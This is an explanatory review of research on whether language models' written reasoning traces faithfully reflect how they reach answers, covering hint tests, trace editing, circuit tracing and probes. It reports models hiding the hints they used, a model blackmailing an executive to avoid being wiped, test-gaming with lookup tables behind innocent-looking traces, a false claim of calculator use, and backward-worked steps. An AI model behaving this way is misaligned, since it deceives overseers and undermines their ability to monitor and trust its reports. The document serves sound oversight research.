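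The judge was also unreliable. It agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. If all three figures describe the same sample, it wrongly reported a mention in about one in ten traces that had none. If errors at that rate were independent, the judge would report at least one mention in 16 traces more than 80% of the time, even for a model that never mentioned the hint. The error rate must have been lower for the hints with flat curves, but false reports could account for much of the increase with the professor's opinion. Zaman and Srivastava repeated their deletion and unlearning tests on traces without any hint-related words, and those findings held.

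Their third argument is better. They separated two routes by which a hint can affect the answer, by mixing prompts and traces from the hinted and unhinted runs. Let p(prompt, trace) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. Then

direct effect = p(hinted prompt, original trace) − p(original prompt, original trace)

indirect effect = p(original prompt, hinted trace) − p(original prompt, original trace)

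Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with the original prompt and trace. If adding the hint to the prompt raises it to 0.30, the direct effect is 0.20. If instead the prompt stays the same and swapping in the trace from the hinted run raises it to 0.35, the indirect effect is 0.25. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the small models showed a clear indirect effect on every set of questions, even though the traces contained no mention of the hint. The two effects were often similar in size. When the hint was the answer key in metadata, the direct effect was generally larger.

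So the unmentioned hint influences the answer partly through the trace. This alone does not show that the model reasoned its way to the answer, because a trace written to justify D would also push the model towards D. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) looked at where in the trace the push occurs. They took 40 questions on which a professor's opinion made a 14-billion-parameter model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give the hinted answer. For each question, they chose one trace that gave this answer without mentioning the hint. They moved the first sentence of the trace to a prompt with no hint, let the model finish 100 times and counted the hinted answers. Then they repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end.

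The hinted answer usually became more common gradually over the trace, not because of any single sentence. Some increase was inevitable because Macar and colleagues had chosen traces that ended in the hinted answer, but a trace written merely to announce a decision might have shown the whole increase at once. They also found that the word "Wait", which this kind of model often uses when it begins to reconsider, appeared 30% less often in hinted traces. They call this pattern "nudged reasoning", meaning that the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to go back and check.

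Zaman and Srivastava are therefore right that leaving out a hint does not prove that the model ignored its trace. Their appeal to compression is much less convincing. Saying that a professor favours D takes about six words, and the reasoning models that Young tested wrote traces with median lengths from 827 to 3,818 tokens, with no consistent link between length and disclosure. The omitted hint also affected the result, since in these cases the model gave a different answer without it. A trace that attributes the answer entirely to other considerations misstates the cause, even if each of those considerations played some part.

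### Hints that need working out

In all of these experiments the hint revealed the answer, so the model could use it without writing anything down. In August 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, responded with a study of clues that took more effort to use. It gave models questions that they could not feasibly answer without a clue, and tested whether an automated monitor could tell from the trace that a model had used one. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), when a model needed its chain of thought to use the clue, the trace almost always contained enough information to show that it had done so.

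This standard differs from requiring the trace to mention the clue, because a monitor can recognise the working that turns a clue into an answer even if the trace never describes the clue as outside help. The result also excludes, by design, any model that can use the clue without writing out the working, so how reassuring it is depends on how much reasoning models can do without writing it down.

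Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *LLM CoTs remain monitorable*, applied the same idea to 11 models, following an earlier experiment on Google's Gemini models. Their complex hints gave a small calculation instead of naming the option. In one, the letters are numbered from A = 0, and the hinted answer is the letter numbered (X + D) mod 4, the remainder when X + D is divided by 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, the remainder is 2 and the hinted answer is C.

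With simple hints, every model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint more often than it would have chosen that answer without the hint. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the excess was at most 5 points, which means little with 60 questions per model. When models followed a complex hint, they wrote out the calculation. Dhoot and Hao point out that the experiment can't show why models so seldom followed the complex hints. The models may have been unable to decode them, or they may be less inclined to behave unfaithfully when asked to reason.

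Dhoot and Hao also measured how much each model needed a written trace to decode various hints, by comparing its accuracy with and without a trace. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could decode a hint based on multiplying large numbers without writing anything, while most of the other models could not. Even when models could decode a hint silently, they usually wrote out the working, and the share of unmentioned hint use did not exceed 30% for any combination of model and hint. Dhoot and Hao warn that this habit of openness could disappear if developers trained models against a monitor.

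### One overseer with the answers, another with a trace

The hint test detects an influence by comparing answers with and without the hint, and uses the trace only to check whether the model disclosed that influence. An overseer who never sees a trace can therefore still discover that a hint matters. If a model answers D in 20 of 100 runs without the hint and in 60 of 100 with it, the hint has raised the rate by 40 percentage points. But the overseer has to know which part of the prompt to remove, and can't tell from the comparison which of the 60 answers would have been D anyway.

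An overseer who reads a single trace from the hinted runs may find a reasonable argument for D. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that hidden influences can steer a trace that sounds plausible and is hard to fault by looking for logical holes. Checking each step for validity does not help if the hint affected which valid steps the model wrote.

In a more realistic case, Macar and colleagues had a small model decide whether to interview a candidate for an IT job, and changed only the name on the résumé to suggest a different gender or ethnicity. Models' traces almost never mention such biases, but someone could measure a bias by comparing decisions across names, without reading the reasoning. Macar and colleagues also compared 500 traces for each version of a résumé and found that some kinds of remark were more common with one name than with another. Any one of those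 remarks might be fair, so the pattern was visible only across many traces.

Reading the reasoning works better than comparing answers when nobody knows what to look for. Anyone who read R1's reasoning about the patient who refused insulin would have learned that the prompt contained the grading code, whereas an overseer with only the answers would have had to suspect the code before testing for it. Both methods are harder to use in the cases that Gema and colleagues studied. If an agent retrieves an email with a preference buried in it, the person comparing answers may not know that there is anything to remove, and the model is less likely to mention in its reasoning that it acted on the preference.

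## Editing and masking the trace: does the answer depend on it?

In hint experiments, researchers change the prompt and check what the trace mentions. They can also leave the prompt alone and change the trace to test for necessity, meaning that the model uses what it writes. If the answer stays the same however they change the trace, the model probably did not need it.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording a trace

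Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, proposed the tests that much later work builds on. A 175-billion-parameter assistant model from Anthropic wrote 100 traces for each question in eight multiple-choice sets. The traces averaged four sentences, far shorter than those of current reasoning models.

In one test, the researchers cut the trace off after each sentence and asked the model for an answer. In another, a second model put a mistake into one sentence, and the original model continued from there. They also had a model reword the beginning of the trace, to check whether the exact phrasing carried hidden information, and replaced the whole trace with rows of dots, to check whether the model benefited only from the extra passes through the network.

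Rewording the trace hardly affected accuracy, and dots did not improve it, so the trace seems to have helped through its content. The result with dots is weaker evidence, because nobody had trained this model to use dots, whereas the maze models had trained on irrelevant records.

For the other two tests, the table gives a score that is 0 if tampering never changed the answer and approaches 1 if it nearly always did.

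| Questions | Trace cut short | Mistake inserted | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logical reasoning) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
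| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Writing a trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three science sets, where the model could usually answer without one. A model can depend on a trace without benefiting from it. On LogiQA the trace changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one percentage point, and on HellaSwag it lowered accuracy.

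On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model also changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On problems that involved adding 2 to 16 numbers, larger models changed their answers less often, and models of every size changed them less often on easier sums. Lanham and colleagues conclude that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks. It seems safer to say that larger models needed the trace less, since a model that can add two numbers in a single pass may still write an accurate account of how it did it.

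The mistake test can also miss dependence on a trace. In one AQuA problem, 30% of "Huhulians" own a TV, 24% of those own at least four, and the task is to find what share of all Huhulians own at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. When the second model changed the 24% to 20%, the original model used the wrong figure and got 6%. This was not one of the options, so the model chose 4.67%, and the test recorded a changed answer. But 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%, so if the model had picked the nearest option, the test would have recorded no change even though the model had followed the mistake.

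A model may also correct the mistake. The answer then stays the same, as it would if the model had ignored the trace, even though the model had to read the mistake to correct it. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) studied such recoveries by altering the traces of nine reasoning models on 600 problems that all nine could solve. Each model then continued from its own altered trace. Changes in style, as well as errors in content, could make recovery harder. A changed answer may therefore mean only that the edited text was unfamiliar to the model.

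### Which steps matter

Reasoning models now write traces long enough that most sentences could be dispensable while a few decide the answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for those few in 20 traces, averaging 144 sentences each, from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. For each sentence, they had the model finish the trace 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it. From the second set, they kept only the runs in which the model replaced the sentence with one that had a different meaning. They then compared the final answers in the two sets using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

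One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model's initial approach gave 20, because it counted four binary digits for each base-16 digit. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits, so the answer is 19. Sentence 13 introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal, and from there the model usually reached 19. Cutting the trace off after sentence 13 and demanding an answer, the method Lanham and colleagues used, misses that sentence's importance because the conversion has only just started. Across the 20 traces, sentences that made plans or reconsidered earlier work mattered more than calculations, which often just carried out an earlier plan.

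Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the network's access to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on later sentences. They see the agreement between their methods as support for both, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20, so the choice of method strongly affects which links between sentences look important.

Macar and colleagues compared handwritten edits with sentences the model might have produced itself. In their main scenario, the model handles email for a company that plans to wipe it that afternoon. It learns that the executive responsible is having an affair, and sometimes it blackmails him. The researchers took traces that led to blackmail and inserted sentences expressing, for example, doubt or ethical concern. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other traces had little effect on the outcome. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at the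 same point in the trace had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail. The model carries only text forward, so a given sentence has the same effect whoever wrote it. The difference must therefore come from the wording and how well it fits the preceding text. So when a handwritten edit doesn't change the outcome, that is weak evidence that the model ignores its trace.

They also found that deleting a sentence once is often not enough, because the model may express the same idea later, so they regenerated the text repeatedly until the idea stayed out of the trace. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after one to four attempts. Their absence made almost no difference to whether the model blackmailed the executive, even though someone reading the trace would naturally take self-preservation as the motive. Removing plans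 for the blackmail had a larger effect. Self-preservation could still be the motive, because the network processes the emails about its shutdown on every pass and might respond to them without stating a motive.

### Are the other steps decorative?

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, reach a more general conclusion: many steps in the traces of leading open models are "decorative". They slightly change the numbers in a step, ask for an answer immediately and see how much the probability of the model's original answer changes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too, then average the two effects:

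True Thinking Score = ½ (|effect with intact context| + |effect with altered context|)

Suppose altering a step lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.40 to 0.10 when they are not. The effects are 0.02 and 0.30, and the score is their average, 0.16. The second comparison matters because a step may look unnecessary when the rest of the trace already supplies the same information.

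On MATH, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% of those written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. "Decorative" is too strong a word for these steps, because the test requires an answer right after each one. A vital early step can score near zero because the model can't yet reach the answer with or without it. The base-16 problem exposed this weakness, which may partly explain why later steps tended to score higher.

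Removing the lower-scoring half of the steps from finished traces largely preserved accuracy. The model could do without those steps once the later ones existed, but it may have needed them to write the later ones. A training experiment gives better evidence that some steps are dispensable. After Nemotron3-Nano-30B trained on 300 shortened traces, its average trace on MATH fell from 732 tokens to 488 and its accuracy stayed at 88%. Roughly a third of the tokens were therefore dispensable. Zhao and colleagues report a 66% reduction, but about 66% is the share of tokens that remained.

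Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that a model can even prefer the right answer more strongly when its trace is damaged. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and measured the percentage fall in the model's margin, meaning how strongly it preferred the right answer to the best alternative. If the margin falls from 8 to 2, the score is 75, and a negative score means the margin grew. On a set of logic problems, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 84.3, while Gemma-2-9B averaged −52.5, although Gemma answered 99% of the problems correctly. Ye and colleagues call Gemma's result a lack of functional dependence on the trace, but the trace plainly affected the model's confidence. Because they removed the later steps each time, the experiment can't separate the effect of the error from that of the shorter text.

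### Dependence without an accurate account

A trace can influence the answer and still misdescribe what caused it. In Zaman and Srivastava's mediation experiments with planted hints, traces that never mentioned a hint still carried part of its effect on the answer. They did so partly by making the other options less likely, so an overseer looking for arguments in favour of the hinted answer could miss some of the influence.

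In their larger reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, the indirect effect was negative when the hint was an answer key in the question's metadata. Transferring the hinted trace to a prompt without the hint made the hinted answer *less* likely, even though the model gave that answer when the prompt included the hint. The trace did affect the model's answer, but a direct influence from the prompt must have outweighed it. A test that checked only whether the trace affected the answer would give a positive result despite this direct influence.

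*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) sets a higher standard for treating the written text as the cause of an answer. Changing a relevant step should change the answer, equal extra computation without that content should not give the same benefit, and the model's commitment to an answer should follow the text instead of forming earlier inside the network. The first two conditions resemble the tests by Lanham and colleagues, while the third requires looking inside the network.

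Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, intervened there directly. They took the network's internal representations at the positions of the trace and replaced them with representations from a run without a trace. They then did the same at randomly chosen positions outside the trace, as a control. At each layer of the network, their index is

(trace drop − control drop) / (trace drop + control drop)

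where each drop is the fall in the log-probability of the answer, and negative values count as zero. Drops of 3 and 1 give an index of 0.5. On 20 yes-or-no questions, the average across layers was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 0.0065 for the larger Phi-4, which had less specialised training in reasoning, and zero for Qwen3-4B.

A model can have a low index and still use its trace, because earlier layers may already have copied information from the trace to other positions. The index is also zero if replacing other positions does just as much damage. The published figures also appear to contain a copying error, since the rows for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are identical in every column.

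### Measuring what the answer draws on

Most of these experiments require someone to choose an edit. Jia, Benton and Easley wanted measures that would work on any task without one. For sufficiency, they use the entropy H_q(A|C), where *q* is a separate model that tries to predict the answer A from the trace C. For the other two conditions, they use masks, which stop the answer from drawing on chosen earlier tokens through attention, the network's mechanism for using information from elsewhere in the text. Let *p* be the original model's answer probabilities and P the prompt. Then

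direct effect: KL-DE = D_KL(p(A|P,C) ‖ p(A|C))

necessity: KL-Nec = D_KL(p(A|P,C) ‖ p(A|P))

KL-DE measures how much the answer probabilities change when a mask hides the prompt, and KL-Nec measures how much they change when it hides the trace. Each divergence is a sum over the possible answers of the probability with full access times the logarithm of that probability divided by the masked one. For example, if a model with full access gives D a probability of 0.9 and the only other option 0.1, and hiding the prompt changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, KL-DE is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.33 bits. If hiding the trace doesn't change the probabilities, KL-Nec is 0.

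Even when the prompt is hidden from the answer, the answer can depend on more than the words of the trace. The trace tokens can still attend to the prompt, so the network's internal representations at those positions may contain information about the prompt that no reader could find in the text. The answer can draw on those representations, so even when KL-DE is low, something in the prompt might influence the answer without appearing in the trace.

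The third family of measures uses gradients, which show how much the answer would respond to a very small change in each token's numerical representation. If L_A is the loss on the answer (a number that is high when the model finds the answer improbable) and **e**ₜ is the representation of token *t*, the token's influence is

gₜ = ‖∂L_A / ∂**e**ₜ‖

Grad-DE is the prompt's share of the total influence, and Grad-Nec is the trace's share:

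Grad-DE = Σ(gₜ over P) / Σ(gₜ over P, C and A)

Grad-Nec = Σ(gₜ over C) / Σ(gₜ over P, C and A)

If the influences add up to 2 for the prompt, 7 for the trace and 1 for the answer's own tokens, Grad-DE is 0.2 and Grad-Nec is 0.7. A faithful trace should have a low Grad-DE and a high Grad-Nec, but the two shares nearly always move in opposite directions, so they are not really separate evidence. They are also sums over tokens, so a longer trace may get a larger share just because of its length. Both measure the effect of a tiny numerical change, which may differ from the effect of replacing one word with another.

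### A measure that ranked two models the wrong way round

To check these measures, Jia and colleagues compared two models on hinted GPQA questions, using only cases in which the hint changed the answer. Four language models judged that the trace openly attributed the answer to the hint in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Qwen3-8B also scored as more faithful on the entropy and gradient measures, but it scored as less faithful on KL-Nec because hiding its trace changed its answers less.

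Jia and colleagues conclude that KL-Nec is unreliable on its own. They may be right, but this check can't establish it, because whether a model reports a hint is a different question from whether it needs its trace. The hint in the prompt gives the answer away, so a model could report the hint in its trace and still reach the same answer when the trace is hidden. With only two models to rank, each measure also had a 50% chance of getting the order right by luck.

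It is also unclear what counts as disclosure. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Young's two methods of judging the same traces gave results that differed by more than the 35 percentage points separating the two models.

KL-DE has a separate problem when a model is nearly certain of its answer, as models often are after reinforcement learning. In one model trained on code repair, KL-DE rose and fell with the model's certainty, so a high value did not reliably indicate a shortcut. Grad-DE varied more smoothly, and Jia and colleagues used the gradient measures as their main ones. The KL measures can still be useful to outsiders who cannot access a model's internals but can use an open model in its place.

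### Changing the update instead of the reward

Jia and colleagues then used the same idea in training. They kept the outcome reward and the group-based method that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, and did not reward or penalise anything in the trace. They changed only how the training program adjusted the network after it had scored the attempts, in four alternative ways:

- The *update mask* hides the prompt from the answer while the program calculates the adjustment.
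- The *gradient mask* leaves the prompt visible, but stops the program from strengthening the attention links from the answer to the prompt.
- *CoT Gradient* uses only the trace tokens to adjust the network. The same network processes every token, and ordinary training combines the adjustments from all of them.
- *FACT* distorts the network's representation of the prompt in the direction that most increases the loss, and trains the model to cope with the distortion.

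Both masks require a lot of extra computation and memory because they are incompatible with the fast attention software that developers normally use. When the text doubles in length, the extra computation and memory quadruple, while the extra computation for CoT Gradient and FACT only doubles.

In the first experiment, Gemma3-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, learned arithmetic from prompts that included a professor's guess. The guess was right 75% of the time, so the model could earn 75% of the reward by copying it. With ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses and seldom mentioned them. All four changes made the guessed number appear in the trace more often, and CoT Gradient also made the model considerably more accurate when the guess was wrong. Counting mentions is a crude measure because, when the guess is right, a trace that correctly works out the answer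 will also contain the guessed number.

A second test in the same experiment is more convincing. The researchers changed the guess in either the prompt or the trace and measured which change affected the answer more. As ordinary training went on, the prompt's influence grew relative to the trace's. With both masks and CoT Gradient, the two stayed roughly balanced or the trace had more influence, while FACT gave less consistent results. This test should also detect prompt information hidden in the representations of the trace, because changing the prompt changes those representations.

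The code-repair experiment gave faulty programs to versions of Gemma3 with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters and rewarded them for passing tests they could see. The models soon passed nearly all of these tests, but the 4-billion-parameter models passed only about 32% of the hidden tests, whichever training method the researchers used. Many solutions were lookup tables of the visible inputs and their expected outputs. After ordinary training, the traces described a normal search for bugs and almost never revealed the table, and the gradient mask did no better at revealing it. With CoT Gradient, the update mask or FACT, the table usually appeared in the trace as well, and CoT Gradient was the most consistent at both model sizes.

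These changes made the cheating more visible in the trace without stopping it. They have limited practical value here because the lookup table was also in the submitted program, where an overseer could find it without reading any reasoning. Hidden tests would also have caught many of these programs.

The mathematics experiment was closer to a case in which the model needs the trace. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on competition-style problems without hints and was then tested on 1,000 new problems with wrong hints added. The experiment used only CoT Gradient, partly because the two masks required too much computation for responses of up to 10,000 tokens. CoT Gradient matched ordinary training in accuracy on problems without hints, and the model followed wrong hints about as often with either method. But as ordinary training continued, the model became less likely to acknowledge the hints it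 followed, while explicit acknowledgment stayed stable with CoT Gradient. A looser measure of disclosure reached about 90% with CoT Gradient. If that measure again counts any trace containing the hinted number, it is much less informative, because whenever the model followed a hint, a trace that merely stated its final answer would count as disclosure.

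## Circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku: the written method and the one used

Editing a trace can show that an answer depends on it, but not how the network computed the trace or the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) maps part of that computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. This lets us compare, for a few short prompts, the method the model wrote down with at least some of the method it used.

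### Drawing the map

Besides attention, the network has MLP layers, which process the information at each token with artificial neurons. Most neurons are hard to interpret because they respond to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to reproduce the output of the MLP layers from 30 million *features*, very few of which are active at any one token. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6. The researchers labelled them by reading the texts that activated them.

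Replacing the neurons with these features gives a *replacement model*, which is only a rough copy of the original. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tried the method on a small test model in *Circuit Tracing*. Their best replacement chose the same next token as the original on about half of a set of prompts that excluded the easiest ones. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add correction terms that make up the difference. These terms guarantee that the corrected version gives the original's output, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way.

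An *attribution graph* shows how the active features in the corrected version affect each other and the output. The strength of the link from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active the source is and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection. If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 towards a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 2 to that feature's input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so a program prunes the graph. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explained. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

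The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph has a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. It also has what looks like a weaker path directly from Dallas to Austin. Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals, and when they swapped the Texas features for California ones, it answered "Sacramento". Changes in the output are the best evidence in these tests, because the method guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features.

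### Adding 36 and 59

When the model adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, the graph shows parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, combining "something near 36" and "something near 60" into "the sum is near 92". Another uses a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which leads to "the sum ends in 5". Together, these results give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

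Ameisen and colleagues tested the two paths separately. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate of size mostly intact. The model answered 98, as one would expect if it had added 9 to 9 instead of 6 to 9. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, when the same logic predicts 92, so the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact figures.

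The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted the year in a citation of the journal *Polymer*, although nothing in the text mentioned addition. The journal numbers its volumes by year, and volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. Replacing the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. The feature seems to have the same function in both contexts, which makes its label more credible.

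The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it "added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1", and added the tens. Every step is valid, and the network did combine the 6 and the 9, but the graph shows that it estimated the whole sum instead of carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but developed its way of adding because it helped predict the right number. Nothing in this training would have made the model's explanation match its method.

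The model gave this explanation after it had already written 95, so the explanation could not have affected the answer and should not be counted as an unfaithful reasoning trace. If the model had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before answering, later passes could have used the 1 when adding the tens. The trace might then have described the calculation correctly, even if the network still looked up each small sum. The example is good evidence that a model can describe its own computation wrongly when asked about it afterwards, but much weaker evidence about working that the model writes before it answers.

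### Three written calculations

Lindsey and colleagues also examined working that the model wrote before giving its answer. In one problem, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph shows the model computing the square root of 64, which matches what it wrote.

The other two problems required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't work out directly. In one, it gave a value and wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The researchers saw no sign of a calculation in the graph and concluded that the model was guessing, though they could not rule out computation that their method had missed. For instance, the model might have favoured certain digits because cosines of random numbers tend to fall near 1 or −1.

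In the other case, the user said that they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. After finding the cosine, the model had to multiply it by 5. The graph shows features for 4 and for dividing by 5 leading to 0.8, the value the model then wrote for the cosine. The model worked backward from the suggested answer to the cosine, although its text presents the cosine as a step toward the answer. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8.

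Suppose that one checker compares the final answer with the correct one, and another recalculates every step. The true cosine is about 0.755 (taking 23,423 as radians), and five times that is about 3.78. They would reach these verdicts:

| Calculation | Source of the value, from the graph | Answer checker | Step checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| √0.64 | The square root of 64 | Correct | All steps correct |
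| cos(23,423), no suggested answer | Apparently a guess | Wrong, unless the guess was lucky | Wrong cosine |
| cos(23,423), with 4 suggested | 4 divided by 5 | Wrong | Wrong cosine |

The step checker locates the mistake in both cosine problems, which the answer checker can't do. But it would report the same kind of mistake in each, although one value came from a guess and the other from the user. If it allowed rounding to one decimal place, it might even accept 0.8.

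If the user's suggestion were right, neither checker would find anything wrong, although the model still could not calculate the cosine. A model working backwards from the true product, about 3.776, would divide it by 5 and write 0.755, the correct cosine. It would then multiply correctly and reach the correct answer.

Editing the 0.8 might well have changed the answer, since the model could have used the written value when multiplying by 5. The trace would still be misleading about where the 0.8 came from.

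Without using the graph, Lindsey and colleagues confirmed that the model handled the square-root problem differently from the cosine problem, which it worked backwards. They changed the answer that the user suggested in each problem. The model's working on the cosine problem consistently ended at the suggested answer, whereas on the square-root problem it always found the right answer, though sometimes with some second-guessing. An overseer could run the same test without looking inside the network, as in the hint experiments. The graph additionally shows how the suggestion reached the written step.

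### How much the maps cover

These examples show that such things can happen, but not how often. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. They also chose the cosine problems with a clear guess about what they would find. An overseer looking for an unknown fault would not have such a guess. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), estimates that a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. Current reasoning models write thousands of words, and each graph explains the choice of a single token.

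Even a successful graph leaves out much of the computation. The method takes the model's attention as given, so it shows what information moved between tokens but not why. It therefore can't explain why the model used the suggested answer of 4. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to add how attention is computed to the graphs. Lindsey and colleagues think that finding nothing suspicious with their original method should offer little reassurance that a model is safe, because the method could easily have missed the important part.

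Researchers have since applied the graphs beyond hand-picked examples. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes a classifier trained on the structure of the graphs behind correct and incorrect written steps. The classifier could predict which steps were wrong, and changing individual features corrected some of the model's mistakes. The signs of error differed between kinds of task, which limits its use as a general checker. It was also trained to recognise wrong steps, not to flag a correct value that the model had worked out backwards.

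Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model, lists the graphs among the practical tools its researchers used to investigate particular behaviours before release. This still means examining selected cases rather than monitoring everything the model writes.

### Probing for the answer before the trace ends

For longer traces, most recent work uses a less demanding tool called a probe, a small program trained to predict something from the network's internal activity. A probe can run at every point in a trace, although it doesn't map the computation. Researchers can therefore compare the answer that a model's internal activity seems to indicate with what the model has written so far.

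In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from unfinished traces. They compared the probes with a monitor, another language model that read the same unfinished text and reported whether it indicated an answer. On MMLU, whose questions mostly test recall, the probes were accurate almost from the start, and the monitor caught up later. On the harder GPQA questions, all methods started near chance and improved over the trace.

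They measured the mismatch by how differently the accuracy of the probe and the monitor changed as the trace went on, with zero meaning that they rose together:

| Model | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning on easy questions "performative" and the reasoning on hard ones genuine. The contrast is clear for R1 but weaker for GPT-OSS. In one MMLU trace, the probe assigned over 90% confidence to one meaning of "New World Order" before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

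"Performative" may be too harsh, since someone who is fairly sure of an answer can have good reason to check it. In another of their examples, R1 was asked what a line of code would print in Python 3, and the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that was right only for Python 2. At step 38, R1 noted the difference between the versions and corrected itself, and the probe's prediction changed too. A reader who had treated the 90% as R1's final decision would have dismissed the step that fixed the answer.

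Such corrections seem uncommon on easy questions. When the researchers stopped R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, they kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens. Stopping at 80% confidence on GPQA also kept 97% of its accuracy and saved half the tokens.

The study also found that sudden realisations and changes of direction were more common in traces where the probe was less confident. In MMLU traces where the probe stayed above 90% throughout, 2.0% of R1's steps were of this kind, compared with 4.5% in the rest. This is a weaker pattern than the study's summary claims, which is that such steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's prediction shifts a lot. The researchers also found no consistent order between what the model wrote and when the probe's prediction changed. A written "wait" is therefore some evidence of real uncertainty, but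 it doesn't show when, or even whether, the model changed its mind.

### Settled in advance, or still open?

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* probed five small models at an earlier point, the last token before the trace begins. Using yes-or-no questions, it measured the chance that a probe scored a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, where 0.5 is guessing. That chance was at least 0.98 for spotting anachronisms and for judging social behaviour, but between 0.69 and 0.88 for logical deduction, where writing a trace generally helped more.

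They then pushed the network's activity in the direction the probe had found, which often reversed the answer, and the trace tended to change to support the new one. In one case, a model that had answered a question about Lionel Messi correctly now wrote that he was a basketball player. In others, the model stated true premises and drew a conclusion that did not follow. A step checker could catch both kinds of fault, but they arose because the researchers had pushed the models towards wrong answers, and a trace written to support a correct answer may contain neither.

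This shows that the direction affects the answer, but not that the answer was settled before the models started writing. The researchers applied the push at every token after the prompt, so it could also have acted during the reasoning or on the answer. When they did the same to a reasoning model, its answer seldom changed.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports a similar pattern for actions. Before a reasoning model had written any reasoning, simple probes could predict whether it would call a software tool, and changing the internal activity the probes relied on could change the decision. But *Why2Speak* (2026) found the opposite in a model that could either act or abstain. Three-quarters of the way through the trace, probes scored at most 0.68 on the same kind of scale, hardly better than a method that used only the text. At the end, they scored 0.976.

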